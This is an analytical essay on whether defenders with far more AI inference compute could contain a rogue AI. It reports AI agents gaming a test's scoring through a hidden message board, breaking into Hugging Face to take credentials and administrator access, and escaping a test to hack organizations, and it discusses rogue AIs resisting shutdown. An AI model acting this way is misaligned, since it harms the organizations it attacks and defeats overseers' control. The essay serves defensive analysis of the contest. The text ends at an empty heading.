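# Inference compute as AI labor in a contest between defenders and a rogue AI

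## The contest and the question of numbers

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model, rather than to train it. Whoever holds more of it can run more copies of a model at the same time, which is now much like having a larger staff. Each running copy, working on one task, is called an instance, or an AI worker, because it does work that employers would otherwise pay a skilled person to do. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal an AI that has escaped control, the leading models of early 2026 could finish well-defined software jobs that take human experts more than four hours, and the length of the jobs they could finish was doubling about every seven months.

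The resemblance between inference compute and labor matters a great deal in one AI safety scenario, in which a rogue AI pursues its own ends outside the control of its developers and the law. The companies and governments opposing it would probably still own most of the world's chips, so they could put many more AI workers on defense than the rogue could put on attack. If defenders ran 100,000 instances and the rogue ran 1,000 instances of the same model, the defenders would outnumber it 100 to 1. People who study AI risk and computer security disagree about how much that advantage would help.

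### The two sides

The usual reason to expect a rogue AI to seek resources is that resources help with almost any goal. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to survival. They argue that an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will probably also protect itself and fend off anyone who tries to stop it, since it can achieve little once it is switched off.

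For a piece of software, these tendencies amount to a few practical needs. It needs chips to run on. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, frontier models are small enough that a dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster. It needs access, meaning passwords, cloud accounts or a way into someone else's servers. Money would let it rent machines instead of hijacking them. It also needs time before anyone notices, because a defender who finds its machines can turn them off.

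A rogue AI's need for more compute partly conflicts with its need to stay hidden. More compute makes an agent more capable, and a more capable agent is better at getting compute, a feedback loop that human attackers lack. But fast growth leaves traces, and a rogue that limited its activity to avoid detection would grow more slowly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR (2026) added in a June progress report that the agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or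 keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Getting chips was also an obstacle, since models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The defenders are a more scattered group: companies, governments, the people who maintain software, and the AI systems working for all of them. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the target of an attack is often defended by others. A company may buy antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of junk traffic from another, while the developers of its software repair flaws and government agencies pass on warnings. Large organizations keep skilled teams on watch around the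 clock, but small ones cannot afford to, even where an attack on them could do a lot of harm. So the 100,000 defender instances would work for thousands of separate employers, with no common commander, while the rogue's 1,000 could all follow one plan.

The defenders do two kinds of work. They remove weaknesses that an intruder could use, and they catch and shut down intruders that get in anyway.

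### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should not allow, and it can look harmless. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. One of their ways in was a convenience feature of a common data format, which lets a file state that part of its contents is in another file. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models realized that the other file could be any file on the server that processed the upload, including files that held passwords and other credentials.

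Discovery means noticing a vulnerability. Searchers do this by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. An attacker then needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability. Developing one can take much more effort, since many flaws only crash a program and a single flaw seldom gives intruders all the access they need. At Hugging Face, the data-format trick yielded credentials, and a separate flaw in how the servers handled templates let the agents run their own commands. By the next day, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

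Defenders start from the same discovery but have more steps to complete. Someone reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who reproduce it, write a patch (a change to the code that removes the vulnerability), check that the patch breaks nothing else, and release it. Hugging Face ran the faulty code on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw itself. But most software runs on machines that belong to other people, and each owner has to install the patch. Until they do, the exploit still works on their machines, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it.

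Each of these steps has come under strain in 2026. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that since Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. Within one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US federal agencies, which suggests that hurried patches are breaking things. The total shows that flaws can become easy to find without becoming easy to fix, though it doesn't measure how many of them an attacker could use.

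### Watching, tracing and shutting down

Since some flaws will always remain open, defenders also watch for intruders. Computers keep records of who logged in, which programs started and which other machines they contacted. Defenders collect these records and search them for anything unusual, such as a server that suddenly sends data to an unfamiliar address. Nearly everything they find is harmless, so much of the labor is sorting. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model did this sorting, and that several of its warnings, taken together, exposed the break-in.

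Investigation begins once an alarm looks real. Investigators work out how the intruder got in, what it did and in which order, which machines and passwords it accessed, and whether it is still inside. Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had reached, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the credentials. Skipping any part of this is risky, because one stolen password that still works can let the intruder back in.

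An attacker with many instances makes this work harder. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack made no progress. Each one still left something for the defenders to read. In Hugging Face's view, AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and they increase the amount of evidence defenders must interpret.

The last job is to stop the rogue's instances. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. Companies are experimenting with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and cut off the resources they run on. OpenAI says it aims to build a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for severe cases. If a rogue had copied itself to machines in several places, defenders would also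 have to find every copy, since a single survivor could spread again.

### Three things that more compute can buy

An owner of extra chips has to choose how to spend them.

The obvious use of inference compute is to increase headcount, the number of instances working at once. A larger headcount suits jobs that split into independent pieces, such as searching a thousand different programs for flaws. The number of instances a given stock of chips can run depends on the model's size and how fast each instance has to work.

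Extra compute can also increase serial speed, which is how fast a single instance completes steps that must happen in order. For example, an investigator tracing a stolen password from machine to machine cannot identify the third machine until they have examined the second. Working ten times as fast would shorten the trace, but adding nine more investigators would not. An operator can raise serial speed by giving each instance a larger share of the hardware, which leaves room for fewer instances.

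Finally, compute can let a model work longer or more deeply on each task. The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on one task (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A bigger budget lets the model try more approaches and check its results. Withers (2025) observes in *Tipping the Scales* that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly depend on running models for longer.

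The attack on Hugging Face relied on both the number of agents and the amount of reasoning some of them did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on a test, 700 of which joined the attack. One agent passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed a significant part of the group's research into cheating. OpenAI likewise found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident.

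With a fixed stock of chips, defenders must choose between completing more tasks and spending more tokens on each one. If 100,000 instances finish one task each per hour, the same chips could give every task ten times the token budget, but the defenders would then finish only 10,000 tasks an hour. The larger budget makes more sense when the tasks are few and hard than when they are many and easy. The rogue faces the same choice with its smaller stock, and a single ratio such as 100 to 1 doesn't show how either side divides its compute.

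### The question

If defenders hold X times the rogue's compute, how many times more defensive work gets done, and does that decide the contest?

M is the ratio of the defensive work that gets done to the work the defenders would get done with only as much compute as the rogue. In the running example, the defenders have 100 times the rogue's compute, so X is 100. If defensive work were perfectly divisible, M would also be 100. If much of the work has to happen in sequence or wait for a person, M could be 10, or 2. Hugging Face had a small version of this problem. It first sent its attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had compute available but got no work out of it until it switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

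Let N be the multiple the defenders need to win. N depends on the offense-defense balance, which Withers describes as the relative advantage of attacking versus defending, particularly the ratio of resources each side needs to succeed. Lohn recounts an old rule of thumb that an invader in land warfare needs three times the defender's strength. The common belief in computer security is that attackers have the advantage, though scholars have not settled the matter. Defenders win if M is larger than N. Depending on N, a lead of 100 to 1 in chips could be far more than enough or not nearly enough.

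Lohn doubts that a single balance exists for all of computer security, and the same doubt applies to N and M. A hundredfold lead may be plenty for reading logs but do almost nothing to get patches installed. X also changes over time. If the rogue doubled its compute while the defenders added none, 100 to 1 would become 50 to 1, so an early lead is most useful if defenders can act on it quickly. The defenders win if they find and stop every rogue instance, or at least keep the rogue too small to do serious harm, and the rogue wins if it grows too large for anyone to remove.

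There are three views on whether defenders would win by having more AI workers than the rogue. One is that they would, because a workforce 100 times as large can find and fix flaws before the rogue reaches them and can watch the networks it might enter. Another is that quality and speed matter more than numbers, so a smarter or faster rogue could beat a far larger number of weaker instances. The third is that defenders could not put most of their AI workers to use, since people must review the work and organizations must act on it.

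Nobody has yet observed a contest with a capable rogue AI. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. Governments have rehearsed such a contest only in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a simulated White House meeting about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, the scenario fixed in advance how far the agents had spread, so the exercise cannot show whether defenders would have stopped them earlier.

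The closest real cases are the break-ins of July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In the Hugging Face case, the agents were mostly trying to get past a test's scoring system. They ran largely on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop agents by stopping test runs. Defenders could not do this to a rogue AI running on hijacked servers. Even with this control, OpenAI was slow to detect what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

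Evidence on how much the number of AI workers matters therefore has to come from neighboring fields: ordinary computer security, tests of AI models, theories of how work divides among workers, and the history of war. Most of it comes from computer security, where both attackers and defenders already use AI workers.

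## How many AI workers a given amount of compute buys

The basic calculation divides the compute available for running AIs by the compute each one needs. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post about the likely size of the first population of human-level AIs, uses this method. Both numbers are hard to estimate. How many instances a chip can run depends on its memory as well as its speed. Converting instances into human workers also requires a guess about how much text an AI must produce to do an hour of a person's work.

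### From chips to tokens

Manufacturers rate AI chips by how many multiplications and additions they can do per second. A model needs roughly two of these operations per token for every parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Each token therefore takes about 100 billion operations.

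One of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do about 15 quadrillion operations per second at low precision. Based on arithmetic speed alone, it could produce about 150,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 instances working at 30 tokens per second each. A test measured 57.5 instances per chip. Some of the difference comes from processing the text that the instances have to read, but much of it comes from memory limits.

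A rack that served one conversation at a time would leave its processors idle almost all the time, because reading the model from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI works through an example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), using the open model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. For every token it writes, the rack has to read the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. The memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so each read takes just under a millisecond and a 1,000-token reply takes about 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for the same reply, including an 8,000-token prompt, takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

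Operators avoid this waste by serving many conversations at once. The rack reads the parameters one time and uses them to write one token in each conversation. If B conversations each get a 1,000-token reply, Epoch AI's formula for the time this takes is:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first quantity is the time the arithmetic takes, and the second is the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. One conversation takes 0.87 seconds and 869 conversations take 1.3 seconds, so the rack does 869 times the work in about one and a half times the time. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so each added conversation slows down the others without increasing the rack's total token output.

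Real racks perform worse than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Still, loading a large model takes a fixed amount of hardware, and extra instances need little more until the rack is full. A rogue AI that gathered enough hardware to run one instance of a large model would usually have enough to run many.

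### Why long-running agents fill up memory

Each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it adds a token. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens. An agent that has worked for hours may have accumulated 128,000 tokens, and its cache would then exceed 4 gigabytes. The chips must read the entire cache to generate each new token.

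A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. With the model loaded, it has room for fewer than 5,000 agents with caches of that size, however fast its processors are. SemiAnalysis reports that long agent conversations strain this memory, so operators have to move some caches to slower storage and bring them back when needed.

An operator could delete the caches instead, but the model would then have to process each conversation again from the beginning. Epoch AI's estimates of world capacity, which treat every request as new, show how much this would reduce output. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Together they could generate about 20 billion tokens per second in reply to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token prompts. Output falls by a factor of 40 when prompts are 16 times as long.

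Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many AI workers a set of chips can support. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If defenders had newer chips than the rogue, comparing the two sides' arithmetic speed would understate the defenders' lead.

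### Measuring agents per chip

The figure of 57.5 instances per chip comes from a test designed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the firm recorded every step three open models took to fix problems in real public code. The test replays these recordings on a computer system and adds simulated agents until the system can no longer keep up. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens and sometimes exceed 130,000. When a simulated agent uses a tool, such as running a program, it waits about as long as the real tool would take, typically one second.

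NVIDIA published results for running DeepSeek V4 Pro with at least three quarters of requests at 30 tokens per second or faster. A GB300 supported 57.5 agents, while an H200, from the previous generation, supported 1.4. NVIDIA sells both chips, but Artificial Analysis designed the test and keeps its recordings private so that companies can't tune their systems to them.

A GB300 has only about twice the memory of an H200, so the chips alone can't account for a forty-fold difference. NVIDIA attributes much of it to the fast links that let 72 chips work as one machine. Even at half a byte each, DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters alone would fill nearly six H200s. On a rack of GB300s, the same parameters take up about 4% of the memory and can serve thousands of agents.

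The test covers open models, so the corresponding figure for a frontier model has to come from estimates of the world's AI workforce.

### Epoch AI's estimates of the AI workforce

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for Epoch AI how many agents the world's new chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, limits how many AI chips companies can make. Li and Bye took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the shipments could equip, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run.

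By one estimate, agents using the most capable models could work as many hours per week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this implies roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at the same time. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

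These totals assume that all the chips run agents all the time. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying users. If only that share ran agents, the frontier estimate would fall to between 7 million and 33 million. Delays in building data centers could also mean the chips start work later.

Together, the two estimates imply that each chip could run roughly one to five frontier agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. The frontier figure assumes the same chips could run only 33 million to 170 million agents.

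A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It began with the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalent chips that it believed OpenAI used for inference (an H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). It then estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could write 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day on those chips. A second method, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two to get a median of 19 trillion.

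The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On this measure, OpenAI had 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 often needed far more words than a person for the same job. In tests by METR, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Eight hours of human work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have had between 2.4 million and 24 million AI workers.

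Most of the uncertainty comes from that last conversion:

| What Epoch AI had to assume | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total stock of chips | 0.8 million to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Share of the chips' rated arithmetic in use | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Arithmetic for each GPT-5 token | 100 billion to 600 billion operations | 6 |
| Tokens for one day of human work | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

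Some earlier researchers divided the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power instead of counting tokens. For OpenAI's chips, that method gives only about 100,000 workers.

The 2025 and 2026 estimates count different things, so the difference between them does not measure a year of growth. The 2025 estimate covers one company's inference chips and measures how much human work their output could replace. The 2026 estimate covers three years of world chip production and counts working hours, regardless of how much an agent gets done in each hour.

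An instance writing 30 tokens per second around the clock produces about 2.6 million tokens a day. That is as much as 11 people think in a working day, but by the METR comparison it equals the work of between a third of a person and three people. The rogue's 1,000 instances might therefore equal anywhere from 300 to 11,000 people, and the defenders' 100,000 instances anywhere from 30,000 to more than a million. If both sides use the same model, the uncertainty applies equally to both, and the defenders still have 100 times as many workers.

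### Karnofsky's count of copies

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, makes an early version of the argument that compute can be counted as a population. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the developer would finish training with enough chips to run a huge number of copies. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that the training compute could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

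Karnofsky used the figure to argue that even AIs with ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering and out-resourcing it. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until their population reached the billions. Other writers had focused on AIs that become vastly more intelligent than humans.

A large population of AIs helps whichever side controls it, so the same calculation applies to the defenders. Karnofsky assumed that AIs around the world would coordinate against people, including most of the AIs that people were trying to use for help. If the rogue is instead a small group of instances, and the AIs on the companies' chips do what their operators ask, the several hundred million copies work for the defenders. The argument that a defensive workforce could outnumber a rogue therefore depends on those AIs being trustworthy.

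### Fast agents or many agents

The amount of AI labor depends on how fast each copy works as well as on the number of copies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. A more detailed table in the same forecast gives fewer and slower copies, with 600,000 running at 430 tokens per second.

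The forecast dates from April 2025. For its headline number, Dean assumed that the leading company would later design its own inference chips and that research would shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while making it much more capable. The numbers are a poor guide to what today's chips can do, but Dean's explanation of the tradeoff between speed and number of copies still holds because it follows from how memory works.

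Dean considers 1,000 of the imagined chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters. To run the most copies, the operator puts the whole model on every chip. On each chip, the parameters take up 5 terabytes, and another 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 conversations, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies. A chip has to read all 16 terabytes to write the next token in its 440 conversations, so at 720 terabytes per second each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

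To make each copy as fast as possible, the operator spreads the model across groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten conversations. A group reads about 5.3 terabytes for each round of tokens, at ten times the memory speed of one chip. Each copy now writes 1,350 tokens per second, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies.

The faster arrangement runs 30 times as fast with 1/440 as many copies, so the chips write about one fifteenth as many tokens in total. Each read of the parameters serves 10 conversations instead of 440. Dean guessed that a company would choose something in between, averaging 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed over 2027.

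Smaller changes in speed reduce total output much less. In a version of the Artificial Analysis test with slightly different speed levels, Forkast reports that a GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second. NVIDIA's figure at 30 tokens per second is 61,400. At the higher speed, each agent is 50% faster but there are a third fewer of them, so total output is almost the same. An operator can therefore trade headcount for speed in this range, and losses are heavy only at the extremes.

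High speed also takes a minimum amount of hardware, so the side with more chips can choose from a wider range of speeds. On Dean's chips, a rogue with 1,000 slow copies would need only two or three chips, too few for the fast arrangement. The defenders would have more than 200 chips for their 100,000 copies, so they could use 50 chips to run 50 fast copies and still have over 75,000 slow ones. Real chips are different, and people dispute whether a few fast agents would beat many slow ones.

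### Hardware for 1,000 and 100,000 instances

On measured and estimated figures for today's hardware, the two sides of the running example would need about this many chips:

| Model and chip | Instances per chip | Chips for the rogue's 1,000 | Chips for the defenders' 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 | 57.5 | 18 | 1,740 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 | 1.4 | 715 | 71,400 |
| Frontier model on GB300 | 1 to 5 | 200 to 1,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |

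The rogue AI needs only a tiny share of the available compute. To run 1,000 instances of the open model, it needs a quarter of one rack, and those chips would draw about 16 kilowatts. It might need somewhat more in practice, because Nvidia measured 57.5 agents per chip on full racks and a smaller group of chips would be less efficient. A full rack could run more than 4,000 instances. With a frontier model, 1,000 instances would take at most 14 racks, and Nvidia had sold 21,000 racks of GB300s by the end of 2025. The rogue's chips would be hard to notice among these, but it would still need a way to break into them or rent them.

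The defenders' 100,000 instances would also take only a small share of existing compute. With the open model, they need about 24 racks and 1.6 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, more than a thousand times as much. With a frontier model, the defenders would need between 1% and 7% of the GB300s sold by the end of that year. If they used more of their chips, they could have a far larger lead than 100 to 1.

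The defenders' lead in AI workers depends on the type of chip each side has as well as the number. Suppose the defenders have 100 GB300s for every H200 the rogue has. With the open model, they would then have about 4,000 instances for each of the rogue's. If the rogue instead broke into a new data center with GB300s while the defenders relied on H200s, the same hundredfold lead in chips would give the defenders only about 2.4 instances for each of the rogue's.

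Running AI is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. If both sides could use a better method that let every chip run ten times as many instances, the rogue would have 10,000 and the defenders 1 million, so the ratio would still be 100 to 1. But a company might keep its best methods secret, and the defenders would then gain more.

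More efficient inference would let the rogue do more with a small stock of chips. At ten times the efficiency, 1,000 instances of the open model would fit on two GB300s, and 1,000 instances of a frontier model would fit on 20 to 100. So few chips would be harder to find. The rogue would also need to steal less compute to run a workforce that could do real harm, even if the defenders' workforce grew just as fast.

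Unlike better methods, new chips go to whoever buys them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months, and that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. A rogue that stayed on the same hijacked machines would fall further behind each quarter. To keep the ratio at 100 to 1, it would have to break into enough new machines to grow at the same rate as the defenders, and each break-in would be another chance for someone to notice.

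A ratio of instances doesn't account for reliability, since an agent that spends a week on a wrong answer counts the same as one that solves the problem in an hour. It also doesn't account for which tasks AI can do, and Epoch AI's conversion into human workers applies only to jobs that AI can already do. Finally, it omits the compute that defenders have already committed to customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that customers' demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold.

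## The case that more AI workers give defenders the advantage

Defenders with 100 times the compute could search their own systems for vulnerabilities 100 times as hard. In the spring of 2026, several people in computer security argued that this searching is effective enough to decide who wins. An older argument from AI safety supports a similar conclusion about any contest in which one side has most of the resources.

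### Security as a spending contest

Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, published in April 2026, that security now depends on outspending the attacker. His evidence came from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models attacked a simulated company network that nobody was defending. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the models kept getting further as their budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Breunig put the cost of one attempt by Mythos at $12,500.

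If a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays for tokens, a search that stops early will miss some. A company that spends $50,000 searching its own system should expect an attacker with $100,000 to find one the company missed. The side that can afford more tokens therefore wins, so the company has to spend more tokens finding exploits than any attacker will spend using them.

Breunig compares this to proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses to decide who adds the next batch of transactions. Computers race to find a number that passes a test. They can only find it by guessing, so each computer's chance of winning equals its share of the guesses. "You don't get points for being clever," Breunig writes. Attackers will pay up to what an exploit is worth, so its market value determines how much a defender has to spend. Cheaper tokens don't lower that amount, because attackers can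 buy more of them too.

A rogue AI may not care about the market value of an exploit, but its chips limit how many tokens it can use. An instance writing 30 tokens per second takes about 39 days to write 100 million tokens. In one day, the rogue's 1,000 instances could use up about 26 budgets of that size, and the defenders' 100,000 instances could use up about 2,600.

If finding flaws really worked like mining Bitcoin, the odds would be easy to calculate. Suppose both sides search the same program with the same model, and each hour of searching is equally likely to turn up any given flaw. If the defenders put D units of compute into the search and the rogue puts in R, the chance that the defenders find a particular flaw first is:

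D / (D + R)

At 100 to 1, the defenders' chance of finding a given flaw first is 100/101, or about 99%. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the rogue would still be first to about 10 of them, and one might be enough for a break-in. The formula also assumes that enough searching will uncover any flaw. The programmer antirez disagrees, arguing that a model's ability eventually limits what it can find.

Breunig expects software teams to respond by adding a hardening phase after they write and review their code. AI agents would search the finished code for exploits until the budget ran out. Breunig argues that human input limits how fast a team can develop new features, but only money limits hardening. If so, defenders could assign more AI instances to hardening without adding people to direct them.

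### Pooling budgets through shared code

The defenders' 2,600 daily budgets are less of an advantage when they have many programs to protect. If they spread the budgets evenly over 1,000 programs, each program gets 2.6, while the rogue could use all 26 of its budgets on one.

Defenders can reduce this problem by sharing code. Much of the world's software relies on open-source libraries, code that anyone can read and reuse. After security scares involving two popular libraries, some programmers proposed having AI agents write private replacements for the parts they needed. Breunig argues that this would be a mistake, because if the companies that depend on a library all pay to search it for flaws, it will get more searching than any one of them could afford. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concludes that cheap AI coding makes open-source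 libraries more valuable, because all their users share the benefit of the tokens spent on securing them.

For example, if 1,000 companies use the same library and each pays for one $12,500 search, the library gets $12.5 million worth of searching. A company that wrote its own replacement would have only its own $12,500 to spend on searching it.

Breunig acknowledges that attackers also have more reason to spend money on popular libraries. If one exploit gave access to all 1,000 companies, a criminal might spend 1,000 times as much looking for it, and pooling would leave the ratio unchanged. But a rogue AI with a fixed stock of chips could search harder only by moving chips from other targets. Pooling should therefore help more against a small rogue AI than against criminals in general.

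Pooling also requires cooperation. Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, notes that defense becomes much more expensive if defenders don't share what they learn, because each has to do its own research. Attackers can already spread their costs by using one exploit against many targets. Some pooling is under way. Anthropic committed $100 million in Mythos credits, mainly to a group of companies and open-source developers who maintain critical software. At Breunig's price, that would pay for 8,000 attempts.

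### The strategy-stealing assumption

A rogue AI could also gain power without finding software flaws, for example by earning money or persuading people to help it. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a more general argument for the advantage of superior resources. It considers unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could "steal" it, meaning copy it closely enough to gain about as much influence. Under this assumption, if humans and the AIs working for them held 99% of the world's resources, they could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

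In the comments on the post, Christiano described the assumption as one to make for the sake of argument, without claiming that it is true, and also treated making it true as a research goal.

The mathematical support comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Taylor considers a game in which many players choose their actions at the same time, and the rules then divide a prize among them. The shares always add up to 1, which makes the game "unit-sum". The game is also symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would swap shares. The division can depend on a fact about the world that no player knows.

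Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can guarantee itself an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the others choose their actions. This holds whatever the unknown fact is.

In the proof, the defenders copy the rogue's strategy. If each instance in the running example is a player, there are 101,000 players, the defenders have 100/101 of them, and k is 101. The defenders divide into 100 groups of 1,000, and each group chooses its actions by the same method as the rogue. All 101 groups are then the same size and behave the same way, so each can expect the same share. The rogue can expect 1/101, or about 1%, and the defenders can expect the rest.

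The defenders need to predict only the probabilities with which the rogue chooses its moves, not its exact move. They also don't need a common commander, because each group of 1,000 acts independently and needs no more internal coordination than the rogue has. This helps defenders who work for thousands of separate employers.

A majority can sometimes do much better than its proportional share. In one of Taylor's examples, the people who pick the most popular option split a prize. A majority that secretly agreed on one of 1,000 options would win nearly all of it, but a spy could ruin the plan. Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large group more easily than the reverse.

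Critics think that a contest with a real AI would break most of the theorem's conditions. Defenders have to know their opponent's methods, but a rogue would hide them. Even a known method can be hard to copy, because the best action depends on who is acting and where. For example, a plan for breaking into a bank's servers wouldn't help the bank. Taylor suggests that defenders would have to copy the rogue's general way of turning a situation into a plan, but says it isn't obvious how.

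The assumption that the two sides are symmetric is also doubtful. A successful surprise attack can end the contest before the other side has time to copy it. Defenders have to obey laws and coordinate with one another, and their AIs may be less capable because developers have made them cautious.

The unit-sum condition fails if the contest can destroy some of the prize. A rogue that didn't need the power grid could threaten to disable it, while defenders who depend on the grid couldn't make the same threat.

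Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, raised the further problem that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that they could leave the choice of strategy to their AI and ask it to gain influence that they could use later. The AI would learn from a still smarter system which resources were worth having. Like Karnofsky's count of copies, this works only if the AIs are trustworthy.

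### How large a lead is safe

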